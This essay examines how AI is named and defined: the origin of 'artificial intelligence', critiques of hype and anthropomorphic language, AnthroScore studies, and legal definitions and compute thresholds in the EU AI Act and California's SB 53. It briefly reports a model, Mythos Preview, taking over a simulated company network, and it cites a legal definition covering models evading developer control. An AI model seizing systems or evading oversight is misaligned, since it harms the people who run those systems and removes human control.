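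The term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in a 1955 funding proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a summer research project at Dartmouth College. AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning* quotes their plan for ten men to spend two months working on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. They expected to make a significant advance that summer on at least one problem, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves.

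Bender considers the term "artificial intelligence" marketing from the start. In her account, the four needed a label that would unite varied problems, appeal to funders and separate their work from cybernetics, the neighbouring field associated with Norbert Wiener. She also thinks that calling their main claim a conjecture saved them from having to support it. Funders could also have read the word as an admission that nobody had yet shown the claim to be true. "Artificial intelligence" was a fair name for a research goal, but it becomes misleading when people apply it to a finished product and take it to mean that researchers have reached that goal.

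Some participants in the Dartmouth workshop disliked the term "artificial intelligence". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred "complex information processing" and used it for years. AI Myths cites David Leslie, who wonders whether Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* would have found as many readers under the title *Super Complex Information Processing Systems*. It might not have, but the size of a book's readership does not show whether its argument is sound.

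The essay that Bender and Hanna read aloud describes the choice of the name "artificial intelligence" as ironic, because today's neural networks, with their continuously adjustable weights, have more in common with cybernetics than with the logical rules that dominated AI research for its first fifty years. The name survived an almost complete change of method, so nobody can learn from it how a system works. Bender adds that it covers unrelated tools, such as programs for predicting protein shapes, playing Go and matching photographs, and that grouping them suggests a single flexible machine when each is built for its own purpose. Her description fits those examples well but fits current language models less well, because one model can translate, write code and play unfamiliar games.

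In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized his fellow AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", a complaint that Bender and Inie quote. Mnemonics are short names that remind programmers what each part of a program is for. McDermott argued that a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is assuming what he ought to prove, and may mislead himself most of all. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, then trying to convince somebody that it does part of what understanding involves.

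His remedy also works against dismissive names, since a programmer who called the loop MERELY_COPY would be assuming an answer too. The name G0034 implies neither ability nor inability, so the researcher has to supply evidence for either. Anthropic researchers came close to meeting this standard when they wrote that a model "plans" its rhymes, because they specified what they meant by planning and tested it by intervening in the model. Their evidence would have been the same if they had called the process G0034.

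### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

The US government adopted a grander name for AI, "superintelligence", in September 2026. Researchers generally use that word for a system that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. President Trump's order to federal agencies kept the old legal definition of AI, so the official term also covers far less capable systems.

The new term soon appeared in diplomacy. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement reported in The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). According to the American account, both governments agreed on the term, but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it. The two names do not commit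 the governments to different things, but they could cause trouble if officials later disagreed about whether an incident with an ordinary AI system belonged on the agenda.

Four days after the American announcement, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. So people who don't want to slow AI down also use inflationary names, and a government can use one to make a technology sound worth racing for.

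### Counting human-like language

Individual examples cannot show whether such language is becoming more common, so researchers have counted it in large collections of text. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2024) developed a measure called *AnthroScore*. They take a sentence about a piece of technology, hide the words that refer to it, and use a language model to estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. The score is

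A = log(P(human pronoun) / P(nonhuman pronoun)),

where the human pronouns are words such as "he" and "she" and the nonhuman ones are words such as "it". Suppose the sentence is "The model refused to answer" and the probabilities are 0.3 for human pronouns and 0.2 for nonhuman ones. With natural logarithms, the score is about 0.4. For "We trained the model on news articles", the probabilities might be 0.001 and 0.4, which gives about −6. (These probabilities are invented.) The method needs no list of forbidden words, so it can detect a human-like description that uses none of the usual ones.

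Cheng's team applied the measure to 15 years of research papers. The average score rose steadily over that time, and papers about language models had the highest scores. News headlines scored higher than the research papers they reported on.

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund examined more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 news articles published in the six months before and six months after ChatGPT's launch. They used software to sort the sentences by the kind of situation described, then read part of the material themselves. After the launch, attention to AI rose about tenfold, and the coverage linked AI more closely with danger. The human qualities that journalists ascribed to AI also changed. Lin cites further work that found personification in UNESCO's guidance on generative AI, so journalists and companies are not the only ones who personify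 it.

These counts do not show why writers chose their words. A researcher may write that a model "learns" because textbooks do. Headline writers like short, active verbs for any subject, which may explain part of the gap between headlines and papers. The technology also changed during those 15 years. "The model refused to answer" is a natural description of a chatbot but would have been an odd one of a spam filter. A rising score could therefore reflect exaggeration, habit or a real change in what the systems do. AnthroScore also covers only one side's language, because it does not measure how often people say "just" or "merely".

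Entries from the Associated Press Stylebook, reprinted in *AI*, tell journalists not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems or give them gendered pronouns. Journalists can follow this advice and still report everything a system did. The entries also say that such systems can emulate aspects of human work and cognition, though often only to a limited extent.

### The charge of manipulation

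A speaker who chooses a name for its effect is a manipulator only if the name gives listeners a false belief and the speaker knows this or does not care.

AI Myths describes a case where the charge seems fair. A company called Predictim claimed to use "advanced artificial intelligence" to screen babysitters. Put more plainly, its software scanned their social media posts and pictures and scored them for things like bullying and "attitude". Such software could not reliably recognize irony, and similar tools had wrongly flagged posts by African Americans. British police had used an image program that mistook sand dunes for nudity. The plainer description was an honest correction because it gave parents information that mattered in deciding whether to trust the scores. The company closed after public criticism. Its critics also wanted to persuade people, but their description was still accurate.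 They said much more than that the product was "just software", which would have told parents nothing about its errors.

Critics often point to companies' financial motives. Bender says that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). Companies have a reason to exaggerate to investors, but they also have a reason to make the same product sound ordinary to regulators. Huang, who sells the chips that AI runs on, calls AI ordinary software, and Andreessen, who invests in AI, calls it math. A speaker's profit from AI therefore does not show whether they are overstating or understating it.

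Not all warnings about AI come from people selling it. Muldowney names Geoffrey Hinton among those with industry interests, but Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. He could still be mistaken about them, but finding out would require examining his reasons, just as it would if he had stayed.

Both sides use loaded names, but that does not make them equally accurate. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, expecting Mythos Preview always to succeed was closer to the truth than expecting it always to fail. Expecting failure was more accurate on the industrial simulation, which the first version never completed. Judging either description requires checking it against particular tasks, not assuming that the truth lies halfway between the two.

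The economist Brad DeLong raised a related difficulty after Bender and Hanna presented their book *The AI Con* in Berkeley. In *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event* (2025), he agrees that the boom is "ludicrous and delusional" but insists that people are developing and using real technologies. He notes that many people whose everyday judgement seems good now believe they will build a "digital god" within a decade, and that something must have set off such strange beliefs. Their belief may still be false, but showing that companies exaggerate does not explain the results that impressed so many people.

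A joke name like SALAMI can make a sales pitch less persuasive, but it also makes true reports sound as silly as false ones. "Will a SALAMI take over the world?" sounds absurd partly because salami is a sausage. "A SALAMI took over a simulated company network" sounds just as absurd, although Mythos Preview did take over such a network.

### Definitions in law

Lawmakers need definitions that a company cannot escape by renaming its product. AI Myths recounts that the European Union's early White Paper on AI described AI as technologies that combine "data, algorithms and computing power". This was too broad because, as members of the Dutch group ALLAI pointed out, it covers every piece of software ever written. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act instead listed techniques, including machine learning, logic-based methods and "statistical approaches". Under that draft, calling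 a product "just statistics" would have confirmed that the law applied to it.

The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, dropped the list and defines an AI system mainly by what it does. The system must run on a machine, operate with some autonomy, and infer from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The Act then adds duties according to use. For example, it classes systems that rank job applicants as high-risk, whether the seller calls them AI or applied statistics.

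The word "infer" is the difficult part of the Act's definition. The Act's preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude some uses of simple statistical methods such as linear regression. A hiring program with handwritten rules could therefore fall outside the Act even if it were as unfair as a trained one. The boundary between simple statistics and AI remains open to argument, so a company may still benefit from claiming that its product is simple statistics.

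The AI Act and California's SB 53 both use the amount of arithmetic done in training to identify the most powerful general-purpose models, though people who call AI "matrix multiplication" cite that arithmetic as a reason not to worry. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. SB 53, passed in 2025, covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

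A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C is about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵. That is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released later in 2024, uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴. It falls below both thresholds, although DeepSeek reported that it did better than Meta's model on most tests. Computation is easy to measure before anyone has tested a model, but better training methods can make a fixed threshold a poor guide to capability.

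The thresholds also don't account for what happens after training. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC Prize's games with one harness than with another, although its training computation was the same. Both laws allow some correction. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose one. California requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes.

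SB 53 also defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model evading the control of its developer or user, and conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. A prosecutor would not have to show that the model wanted anything, but lawyers may well disagree about how much oversight is "meaningful" when one employee supervises hundreds of agents.
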